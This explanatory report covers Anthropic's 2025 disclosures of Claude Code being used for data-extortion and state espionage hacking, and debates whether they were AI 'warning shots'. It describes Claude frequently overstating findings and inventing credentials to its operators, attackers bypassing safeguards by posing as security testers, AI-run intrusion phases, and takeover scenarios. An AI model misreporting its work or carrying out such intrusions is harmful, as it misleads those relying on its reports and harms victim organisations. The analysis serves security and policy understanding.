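# The AI-orchestrated hacking campaigns disclosed in 2025, and whether they served as a warning

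## What is a warning shot, and what was disclosed in 2025?

In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) Anthropic labelled the operation GTG-2002 and counted at least 17 organisations as possible victims in a single month, across government, healthcare, the emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than locking the victims' files, as ransomware does. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally passed $500,000. According to Anthropic, the AI did hands-on work inside the victims' networks as well as advising the attacker.

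On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a second campaign, an espionage operation that it attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

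Commentators immediately called the announcement a warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published the following week, said it "serves as a warning" because advances in AI keep arriving ahead of schedule. It is harder to tell whether the two disclosures changed what anyone did while it still mattered, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a warning shot.

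### The idea of a warning shot

Soldiers fire warning shots to make people stop without having to shoot them. Writers on AI risk borrowed the phrase, and this report uses it to mean an early, limited and visible harm involving AI that could prompt action before a far larger harm. This meaning is broader than the one intended by the first people to use the phrase in the field, and the difference affects how we judge the 2025 cases.

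A related but older term is the fire alarm. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered why people leave a building when they hear an alarm but sit still when they see smoke. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In follow-ups, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody risks looking foolish by getting up. He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning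 AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. People would have to act without one or, in a line quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), "not act until it's too late to help much".

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it made more than half of the previously sceptical relevant people, in governments and in AI research, much more worried about existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very able politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets no further than North Korea. Kokotajlo thought such cases unlikely, and gave the version he found most plausible a probability of about 5 per cent, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people yet too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably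 wait for a better chance. A commenter on the post objected that the bar was too high, since by the same measure COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about worse pandemics. The commenter expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds, and said that whether these would warn anyone about more patient and treacherous systems depended on "how much people are willing to generalize".

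Kokotajlo's definition includes the effect, so a warning shot cannot fail. The essayist Gwern objected to this way of thinking in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an incident was a near miss or a minor bug that the developer has already patched. Gwern's example was Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People found its threats against users hilarious because it had no means of carrying them out. Investigations of plane crashes and factory explosions repeatedly find earlier incidents of this kind, after which people took more risks because nothing bad had happened.

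Gwern also took the metaphor literally, so a shot that hurts somebody isn't a warning shot. The 2025 cases don't fit that reading, because organisations lost data. The definition here therefore allows for limited harm, where "limited" is relative to what people feared would come next.

A bigger mismatch is that most of this writing concerns misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of existential disaster. Both 2025 campaigns were misuse, in which people chose the harm and directed the AI to cause it. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence about AIs that might seek power for themselves, but they could plausibly have warned of a larger cyber harm, such as AI-driven attacks that cut off power, water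 or hospital care.

Others have stretched the term in this direction. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) treats an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure as one class of warning shot, and cites the espionage case as a reason to think that such attacks now need less expertise. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and includes AIs that merely have capabilities relevant to national security. A model that shows such skills in a developer's tests has harmed nobody, so under the definition used here it is a capability demonstration rather than a warning shot, though it may alarm a government just as much.

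### Five tests

A signal is an event from which people could have learned that something worse was coming. A warning that worked is a signal on which people acted, in time, in ways they otherwise would not have. The 2025 disclosures were plainly signals. In Anthropic's August 2025 announcement the company predicted that attacks of this kind would become more common, and it published both cases, it wrote, to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. Whether the signals worked comes down to five tests:

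1. The event was visible to people beyond the company and the victims.
2. Those people believed that the AI had done what Anthropic reported.
3. They read it as pointing to greater harm, and did not file it under ordinary crime and spying.
4. It caused action that would not otherwise have come.
5. It left enough time for that action to matter.

An event can pass the tests for a warning shot with one audience and fail them with another, because security staff, AI developers and legislators read different things and have different powers. The tests therefore need to be applied to each group separately.

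People can accept every fact about an incident and still draw a comfortable lesson from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares (2025), imagines a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which AI companies argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defensive AI. Anthropic's own conclusion in November was somewhat similar, in that it said the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". That may well be true, and it is also the conclusion that requires the least change from a company selling AI. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), a fictional scenario by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes developers who train away each alarming behaviour as it appears and then cite the falling number of incidents as proof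 of safety.

The test of action is the hardest to apply, because cybersecurity is always changing and a measure introduced after a disclosure may not have been caused by it. People also disagree about how much to expect of warnings in general. Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argued from the response to COVID-19 that warnings would probably change little. In early 2021 he had urged colleagues to press governments for restrictions on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing". Commenters on the post cited strong government reactions to other events, including the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and several noted that one pandemic is a small sample. One commenter had concluded from the pandemic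 that British policy was easy to influence.

A warning can even backfire. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build general AI, implies that a limited disaster changes little unless it alters what the racers stand to gain or lose. A racer that thinks it is more likely than its rival to avoid catastrophe would respond to such a disaster by speeding up.

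The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, preferred early warnings to late ones because the systems involved are easier to control and the world has longer to work out what the warning implies. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious incidents, researchers and officials have little chance to absorb even convincing evidence. Carlsmith added that attention may not produce a solution if the problem is hard. For the cyber cases, the time that matters is between a credible public warning and the point when nobody can contain the feared capability any longer.

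These tests leave out one of the criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which is whether an event provokes hostility to further AI development. The post's other criteria are whether the event is likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected, whether people attribute it to AI, and whether a policy response is ready. It includes hostility because it aims to judge whether an event could help stop the development of superintelligence. By that standard, a rush of patching and monitoring would be a diversion, but it could be exactly the right response to a warning about cyberattacks.

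### Agentic coding models and the stages of an intrusion

A language model on its own produces text, but the software around an agentic coding model also lets it issue commands to a computer, read the results and choose the next command, so it can work towards a goal without a person prompting each step. If asked to fix a faulty program, it will open the files, run the program, read the error, edit the code and try again. Claude Code does this from the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

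Anthropic said the espionage campaign relied on three developments that had been absent or rudimentary a year earlier. Models had become good enough at following complex instructions, and at coding in particular, to do sophisticated work. They could run in loops with only occasional human input. They had also gained access to outside tools, which in an attack can include network scanners and password crackers.

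An intrusion is a series of tasks, many of which look much like ordinary computer administration. In reconnaissance, the intruder learns which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run, and where they might be weak. The intruder then gets in through a flaw in that software or with a stolen password. The first machine is rarely the valuable one, so the intruder moves through the network, collecting more passwords and using them to reach more important systems. Specialists call this lateral movement. Next, the intruder steals data by copying it out of the network, which is called exfiltration. An extortionist then sends a demand, while a spy may prefer to leave a hidden way back in.

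Anthropic's full report on the espionage case divides the campaign into six phases, adding the choice of target at the start and written handover notes at the end. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent covers only tactical work, meaning the step-by-step labour within the phases, and not choosing targets or approving major steps.

### What a developer can see

Security companies have long published threat intelligence reports, which describe who is attacking whom and how. These reports often include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. AI developers now write such reports about their own users. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse and works with the staff who build the company's safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)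 that GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its internal label for an actor it has observed abusing AI.

A victim sees only the part of an attack that reaches its own systems. Its logs may show a burst of connections or a login at an odd hour, but they do not usually show whether a person or a model wrote a command, though unusual speed is sometimes a clue. A victim can also seldom tell who else is being targeted. The developer of a model that runs on monitored servers can see the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and the timing of both, across every target that an account worked on. Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the espionage work from the tempo of operations, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity.

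Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. It cannot see how people use rival companies' models, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private. Even the cases that a developer could see will not all become public. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* discusses how investigators might trace an AI-assisted pandemic, and says that a provider might keep no record or prefer to conceal the misuse, and that attackers might split their work across several accounts and models. The public learned of Claude's part in the two 2025 campaigns because Anthropic noticed the activity and chose to publish.

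### The sequence in 2025

Anthropic published an earlier report in 2025, which it dates to March, before the extortion report. It covered recruitment scams, a commercial service for running political influence campaigns, and the exposure of login details from internet-connected security cameras, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about three weeks after publishing the extortion case and disclosed it two months after that.

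| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's first threat report of the year, by the company's own dating; Security Boulevard covered it in April as a report of that month |
| June | Anthropic identifies the extortion case |
| 27 August | Anthropic publishes the extortion case |
| Mid-September | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign, then spends ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying those affected |
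| 13 November | Anthropic discloses the espionage case |
| 14 November | Anthropic corrects its account of the attack's peak speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second |

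## What did the AI do in the two campaigns, and what did people do?

Claude had some autonomy in both campaigns, but of different kinds. In the extortion case, one criminal worked with Claude from session to session and let it make decisions that a gang's leader would normally make, such as how much money to demand. In the espionage case, a state-sponsored group let Claude work alone for hours at a time, but people made the biggest decisions. Nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from Anthropic's reading of the attackers' sessions with Claude, and some security researchers have questioned parts of it.

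### The extortion case

The extortionist seems to have worked alone. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, attributed the campaign to an individual outside the United States. By April 2026 Anthropic was describing the extortionist as a Russian cybercriminal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026), which covered a security conference where Klein spoke.

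Anthropic's count of at least 17 organisations covers only one month. Gizmodo reported that the whole operation lasted more than three months, so the total could be higher. The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of instructions to consult in every session, listing preferred methods and the kinds of target to prioritize. Anthropic described the file as only a guide, and said that Claude decided how to get into networks, what data to copy and how to word the threats. In both campaigns, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards mainly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

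Reconnaissance came first and was largely a search for anyone who happened to be exposed. Claude scanned thousands of VPN gateways, the devices through which staff log in to an office network from outside, and wrote programs that sorted the results by country and type of technology. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published, based on the case, the criminal asks Claude to connect to several access points and then find out which organisations they belong to. Finding targets this way helps to explain why the victims had so little in common.

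Once inside a network, Claude scanned it, identified the servers that controlled logins or held databases, and extracted several sets of usernames and passwords. Anthropic described Claude's role in this stage more modestly than in the others, as real-time assistance during live break-ins, including guidance on how to gain greater privileges and move to other machines. This suggests that a person was at the keyboard for much of this stage.

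Claude also wrote malicious software and disguised existing tools so the victims' security products would not recognise them. When the first disguises failed, it supplied others. A criminal without this skill would normally have to buy such tools or find a partner to make them.

Claude then stole Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and defence documents restricted by American export rules. It analysed thousands of individual records and organised them by how the criminal might make money from them. Anthropic said that Claude's decisions included what to steal.

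Claude then helped to set the ransoms by reading the stolen financial records and working out what each victim might pay. It wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, which appeared on the victim's screens as their computers started up. The notes included the victim's finances and number of employees, threats based on the regulations in its industry, and a demand for Bitcoin within 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose after the deadline. Claude also drew up plans, termed "profit plans" in the session records, for other ways to use the data. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or blackmail the people named in it. Anthropic's simulated example of such a plan, for an organisation that relies on donations, includes threatening major donors individually.

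Theft probably suited this use of AI better than encryption would have. A ransomware gang can lock files without knowing what is in them, but someone who threatens to publish files needs to know which ones would harm the victim. Language models are good at reading large amounts of unfamiliar material quickly.

Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many victims had paid or how much the criminal had collected, but the same article called the operation the most profitable criminal scheme involving AI to date.

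It is also uncertain how independently Claude worked. OODA Loop, a security news site, quoted Klein telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, however, Anthropic wrote that people had "remained very much in the loop directing operations", and that the criminal had started with already compromised VPN access. The two descriptions are consistent if Klein meant that Claude took part in every stage, not that it moved from one to the next by itself. The simulated session summary supports this reading, because it lists specific requests from the criminal, such as repairing a tool, finding the financial systems and obtaining citizens' records.

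Anthropic did not report whether the criminal accepted Claude's ransom figures unchanged, what percentage of this campaign the AI carried out, or how many times a person approved its work. Some of Claude's "decisions" may therefore have been recommendations that a person reviewed and approved.

### The framework behind the espionage case

The espionage group wrote an orchestration framework to run Claude Code automatically. An orchestration framework is software that splits an operation into tasks and hands them to AI agents. Each agent was a separate running copy of Claude with a narrow job, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The framework gathered the agents' findings, recorded how far each attack had got and used the findings to set the next tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein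 said the operator would enter a target and click a button to start the framework.

The work was therefore divided among people, the software they had written and the model. Anthropic is inconsistent about which work the software did and which the model did. In one passage, Claude breaks an attack into tasks for other copies of Claude. In another, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic moves the attack from phase to phase. If the software did much of the planning, some of the work that Anthropic credited to AI was ordinary automation that the attackers had programmed.

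The group hacked its targets overwhelmingly with open-source tools that security professionals use to test defences, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Most of its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

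The use of familiar tools could reassure defenders somewhat, since they already know how to look for them. But Anthropic concluded that if an attacker can get this far by combining ordinary tools, many other groups could do the same.

### The six phases of the espionage campaign

The spies chose their targets before Claude did anything, whereas the extortionist had mostly taken whatever targets turned up in a scan. In the first phase of the spying campaign, an operator entered a target organisation into the framework, which then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic rated the AI's part in this phase as minimal.

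The second phase, reconnaissance, ran with very little human help. Claude catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. It kept the work on each target separate so that it could survey many at once. In one of the successful break-ins, it mapped the victim's whole internal network and picked out the databases and other valuable systems. On other targets, it listed hundreds of services. Klein told CyberScoop that at the end of this phase Claude sent back a list of what it had found, and did not start testing the target's defences until a person had reviewed it.

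In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws in the systems on its list, wrote attack code to suit them and tested it. It then wrote up the results for an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. This was the clearest approval point in the campaign, but it came fairly late. In Anthropic's example, Claude had already confirmed that its attack worked by the time a person saw the findings. The operator had to approve using the flaw to break in, but not the probing that found it. After the approval, Claude broke in and began exploring the internal network.

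In the fourth phase, credential collection and lateral movement, Claude gathered passwords and digital certificates from the systems it had reached and tried them on others to work out which systems each one opened. Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of the human role. In its general description of the campaign, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network. In its description of this phase, they only reviewed the credentials and approved access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second account is accurate, Claude could move between less sensitive machines without human approval.

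Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company it queried databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. The sorting would otherwise have needed analysts, who can take a long time to read through a large amount of stolen data. An operator approved only the final choice of what to take. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude had already created a hidden account for later use and downloaded its results before the operator reviewed anything.

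The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude had been producing throughout the campaign. It kept structured notes, without needing human approval, on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected, the methods it had used and the progress of each attack. With the notes, an operator could resume a campaign after an interruption or take over from a colleague without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its lasting access to other teams, which could keep spying after the first operation had achieved its aims.

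### What the approvals were for

Anthropic estimated that each campaign had four to six decision points. It described four: choosing the target, moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials and making the final selection of data. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models themselves still requested approval at the last three of these four.

Klein's description in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) suggests that the exchanges were fairly informal. The operators gave Claude permission to continue or told it to stop, and they also corrected it with replies like "that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

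In the espionage campaign, the people who approved the AI's actions were the attackers. They checked the quality of its work and kept control of the decisions they cared about. People who work on AI safety often treat human approval as a safeguard against an AI doing harm, but that reasoning does not apply here. More human oversight would have slowed the campaign without making its intent less harmful.

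The group's working hours also suggest that the system depended on people. CyberScoop reported that, according to Klein, the usage logs showed a group that mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, whereas a fully autonomous system would not have needed to stop in the evening.

### How many of the attacks worked

In the espionage campaign, the group tried to breach roughly 30 organisations, but most attempts failed. The Wall Street Journal reported that as many as four succeeded. CyberScoop's article opened by incorrectly stating that the group had breached at least 30.

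According to Anthropic, the successful intrusions reached major technology companies and government agencies. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among the victims, but would not say whether any part of it had been a target. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of the successful intrusions.

Anthropic did not break down the failures by phase. The attacks could have failed because of mistakes by Claude, good defences, or Anthropic closing the accounts before an attack was finished. The last explanation is plausible for at least some of the failures, because the group had at most about three and a half weeks between the first confirmed attack and the last ban. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then banned accounts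 over the following ten days.

A group that can attack 30 organisations at once with little extra labour can accept a low chance of success against each, as long as it breaches one or two valuable ones.

### False findings and invented credentials

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings to the people it was working for and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes said it had got into an internal system when it had not.

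Anthropic has been a little inconsistent about how often this happened. Its blog post on the campaign used the word "occasionally" for invented credentials, while Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security said the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning they made up false information. The full report describes exaggeration as common and outright invention as rarer, which may explain the difference. None of the three gives an error rate.

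Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. A false password fails the first time somebody tries it, and people can check a claim to have entered a system by looking for the way in. It is harder to tell whether a document is secret or only looks secret, because that takes someone who knows the subject. A mistake there could end up in an intelligence report.

Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed. Graham made the same point to the House Committee on Homeland Security, adding that the extra checking made the operation less effective. The obstacle seems real but modest. If a person can rule out a false lead in ten minutes, an attacker can tolerate many of them. False leads would hinder attackers much more if each took days to investigate, or if acting on one alerted the victim.

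### Hours of AI work and minutes of human work

Anthropic has described its best-known figure, that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, in several ways. In the full report, it applied the figure to "all tactical work" and estimated the human part as 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In the blog post, it said AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the figure was a share of the campaign's tasks, and that the remaining 10 to 20 per cent consisted of reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models. These are different quantities, and a short task done by a person can matter more than a long one done by AI.

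The two timed examples in the full report are more concrete. In one, Claude finds a flaw, writes an attack and breaks in. The other covers the theft of data from a database. For each, Anthropic gave a range for Claude's working time and a range for the operator's. The human share is the operator's time divided by the sum of the two.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
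|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 2 ÷ 242 minutes = 0.8% | 10 ÷ 70 minutes = 14.3% |
| Stealing from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 5 ÷ 365 minutes = 1.4% | 20 ÷ 140 minutes = 14.3% |

The human share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent. Both ends of that range are unlikely, because the low end pairs the quickest review with the longest job and the high end pairs the slowest review with the shortest job. If longer jobs also took longer to review, the human share would have been about 3 to 5 per cent in both examples.

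That is below the 10 to 20 per cent of effort that Anthropic attributed to people. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because the examples show successful attacks and leave out the choice of targets and the time spent on false leads and failed attempts.

The timings also allow a rough estimate of how many attacks one person could supervise at once. An operator who spent ten minutes on review for every hour that Claude worked could run about seven jobs. At the midpoints of both ranges for the break-in, with six minutes of review for two and a half hours of AI work, the operator could run about 26. These are upper limits, because they assume that the operator loses no time switching between targets. Short reviews matter mainly because they let one person run many attacks in parallel, and only partly because they make any single attack faster.

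Klein told CyberScoop that the operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a similar estimate, which he called preliminary, of a ten-person team with one human manager. One manager to ten workers is close to the lower end of Anthropic's range for the human share, but this adds little support because all of these figures come from the same company's investigation.

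Ten people are not many for a government that already employs hackers. For the Chinese state, the main uplift, meaning the extra speed, scale or depth that an attacker gains from AI, would be doing the work of several ten-person teams without recruiting or training anyone. A lone criminal has more to gain, since without AI they may have no team at all. Speaking about the extortion case, Klein told The Verge that a single person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated actors, according to OODA Loop.

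### The corrected request rate

Anthropic's blog post first gave a peak speed that was hundreds of times too high, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The full report gives the lower peak of several requests per second, although its summary still describes the speed as "physically impossible", which is fair if it refers to people typing.

The correction does not undo Anthropic's argument from the speed of the requests. No person could write several requests a second for long, so the lower rate is still good evidence that the attackers had automated the work. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because a simple script can also send requests that fast. Anthropic also found a large disparity between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, which it took as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen material rather than writing explanations for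 a person to read.

### The work that the percentages leave out

None of these figures includes the work of building the framework, and the timed examples begin after it was in place. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," Klein told CyberScoop. People had to write the software, set up servers, connect the hacking tools to Claude and make sure that each step followed correctly from the one before.

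Anthropic has not said how long the framework took to build. Suppose that two programmers spent a month on it, or about 320 hours between them. That is nearly 11 hours of human work for each of 30 targets. Six approvals of 20 minutes each, the highest of Anthropic's figures, would take two hours for each target. On these assumptions, people would have spent about five times as long preparing each attack as supervising it.

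The balance shifts if the attackers keep using the same framework. Those 320 hours, spread over 3,000 targets, would come to about six minutes each. In April 2026 SiliconANGLE quoted Klein as saying of the espionage campaign, "Once it was built, it was fairly easy." So the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is best read as an estimate of the labour needed to run attacks once the system exists. It is of little use for judging how hard it is for a new group to get started.

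Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had also set up many accounts, with separate copies of Claude working on different parts of the attacks, and had routed its activity through a network that concealed its origin. People also had to decide which organisations were worth spying on and use what they stole. A state agency has staff for all of this, but a criminal working alone would have to do without some of it.

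Building the framework took more human skill than any other part of the espionage campaign, but it was also the easiest part to copy. Even in 2025, states were not the only ones who could build one. Researchers at New York University had developed a similar framework earlier that year, CyberScoop reported, and had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, with people still setting the targets and reviewing what to take. By then, free downloadable frameworks also reproduced much of the original design.

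### Two kinds of autonomy

In November Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation from the extortion case because people intervened much less often despite the larger scale. Claude did work longer without supervision in the espionage campaign, but it had a narrower range of decisions to make. People set the strategy, whereas in the extortion case, by Anthropic's account, Claude made strategic choices about targeting and money as well as technical ones.

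The difference probably comes more from the attackers than from the model. A spy agency has specific targets and superiors who want specific information, so it has good reason to approve each major step. A criminal who wants money from anyone who will pay can leave more choices to an AI, as long as the results are profitable. Nothing in either account suggests that a criminal group with a similar framework would have needed as many approval points as the spies used.

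| | Extortion case (GTG-2002) | Espionage case (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Apparently one person, whom Anthropic later described as a Russian cybercriminal | A group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state |
| Aim | Money, through threats to publish stolen data | Intelligence, and lasting access for other teams |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations in a month, mostly found by scanning for exposed systems | Roughly 30 organisations that the operators selected |
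| Autonomy | Claude took part in every stage and made choices about what to steal and how much to demand; a person directed the work closely, and Anthropic gave no percentage | Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work; people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign |
| Result | Theft of personal, medical, financial and defence data; demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000; payments unknown | As many as four successful intrusions, with sensitive data stolen in some; most attempts failed |

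## How strong is the evidence behind the two reports?

Anthropic has not published the logs behind its two reports or named any victims. It made four claims about the espionage case: that hackers broke into real organisations, that Claude did most of the tactical work, that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, and that the campaign marked a fundamental change in how attackers use AI. The evidence for the break-ins is fairly good, but it is weaker for the other three claims. Much of the argument in November 2025 was confused because people accepted or rejected all four claims together.

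### Did the break-ins happen?

The day after the announcement, Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", so defenders could do nothing with the report. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had sharing agreements with, but had not wanted to release them to the public.

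The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints. A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that Anthropic had not even identified the attackers' tools. djnn wrote that Anthropic's account "smells like bullshit" because readers could verify so little of it.

This is a good criticism of the report's usefulness. An organisation that suspected it was among the 30 targets had nothing to look for in its own records. Klein's reply only partly answers the complaint, because security companies regularly publish indicators without naming victims. Volexity had done so a month earlier in a report on hackers with suspected links to China.

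The break-ins very probably happened, and the missing indicators are only weak evidence that they didn't. Anthropic had told affected organisations and the authorities about the campaign, and any of them could have disputed its account. Graham then repeated the account under oath to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and said that one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems had set off the investigation. Inventing a campaign and swearing to it in Congress would have been an enormous risk for the company.

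The number of successful break-ins is less certain. Claude sometimes told its operators that it had entered a system when it had not, so a transcript recording a success does not prove one. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of intrusions, but did not explain how. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had decent reasons not to publish them, since they would contain stolen data and show how to carry out the attacks. It could still have let an independent investigator read them in private, but neither of its reports mentions such a review.

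The published evidence for the extortion case is weaker. Anthropic counted only possible victims, and the session summary, instruction file and ransom note it released are all simulations. But any organisation that received a ransom note has its own evidence of the crime, whereas a victim of spying may never notice it.

### How much of the work did the AI do?

Tentler also doubted that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", as TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported. He asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time. He complained that everyone else had to put up with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations, in remarks that also appeared in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

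Anthropic's figure was an estimate of how much of the tactical work Claude did, though Tentler seems to have read it as a success rate. Claude could have done 90 per cent of the work and still failed most of the time, which is roughly what Anthropic described. The attackers had the same trouble with the model that Tentler did, but they could tolerate far more failures.

Other people had also got models to do comparable things. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University, describes a prototype that runs a ransomware attack with no human operator. Once the attacker has access to a computer, a language model surveys it, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note. The researchers tested the prototype in isolated simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They used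 two open-weight models from OpenAI, although CyberScoop described the model as a version of ChatGPT.

In one run on the simulated company server, the larger model identified nine of ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine. It refused to print the files' contents, but the program continued without that step, and only the personal details in the ransom note were lost. The smaller model was much less reliable. In eight runs where its encryption code worked at all, it followed the intended method only once. A complete run would have cost about 70 cents at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices.

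The experiment answers Tentler's objection for only part of an attack, because the prototype does not break in, gain greater privileges, move between machines or evade security software. Those tasks made up much of what Anthropic credited to Claude. The test machine was also isolated, with nobody defending it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. She also wanted to know how often people had intervened and how reliable Claude's output had been. Anthropic had partly answered the question about intervention with its count of decision points and its two timed examples, but it has not answered the one about standard tools.

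In his opening statement to Congress, Graham said that Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work "that previously required humans to do". But hackers have used scanners and password crackers for decades, and these can run for hours unattended. If Claude started a two-hour scan and then read the results, Anthropic may have counted the whole two hours as AI work. To measure uplift, someone would have to compare the campaign with what the same operators could have achieved using the same tools and ordinary scripts. Graham's preliminary estimate of a ten-person team is an attempt at this, but he did not explain how Anthropic had reached it.

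Academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also doubted the percentage. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many details believable, including the hallucinations and the low success rate, but thought the story was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said it remained difficult to link the complex phases of an attack without human checks. She called the campaign "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic's full report describes much the same arrangement, so her disagreement is partly with the word "autonomous".

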